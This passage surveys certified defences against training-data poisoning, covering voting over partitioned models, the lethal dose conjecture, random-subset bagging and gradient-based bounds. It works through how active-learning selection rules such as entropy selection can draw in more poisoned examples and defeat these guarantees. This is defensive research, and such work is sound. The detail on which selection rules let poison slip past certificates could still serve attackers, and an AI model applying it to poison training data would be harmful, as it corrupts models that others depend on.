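*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by giving each small part of the data to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. An active learner with 1,000 labels on a task that needs 100 could then tolerate only around ten poisoned examples. If the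 conjecture is right, voting is already close to the best possible defence when the individual models learn efficiently, so a better voting scheme may not help much.

Other certified defences train each model on a random subset of the data. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives guarantees for a family of such methods, including bagging, which draws the subsets with replacement. Suppose each model trains on 50 random draws from 1,000 labelled examples. If five of the 1,000 are poisoned, as under random acquisition in the earlier example, about 78% of the models train on no poisoned examples. If 45 are poisoned, as under entropy selection, only 10% do, and voting can guarantee nothing. Drawing random subsets after selection therefore does not make up for a selection rule that has already picked too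 many poisoned examples.

Purely random acquisition mostly avoids dependence on earlier selections, because no model influences which examples the learner labels. The guarantee can then apply to the pool itself with little change, but the learner gives up the reduction in labelling that active learning offers.

Some certificates work without voting. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) bounds the damage from an attacker who adapts while the model learns from a data stream, and uses the bound to choose the strength of regularisation or added noise. Of these results, it comes closest to a guarantee for regularisation, but it covers only estimating an average and training linear classifiers, not a confidence penalty in a deep network.

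*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) covers any model trained with standard gradient methods. It bounds the effect of changing a limited number of training examples, though the bounds may be too loose to certify a model that is safe. To use this method in active learning, a defender would also have to show that poison could not change which clean examples the learner selects next. That would be difficult when many examples have nearly equal uncertainty scores, because a tiny change in the model could change the selected batch.
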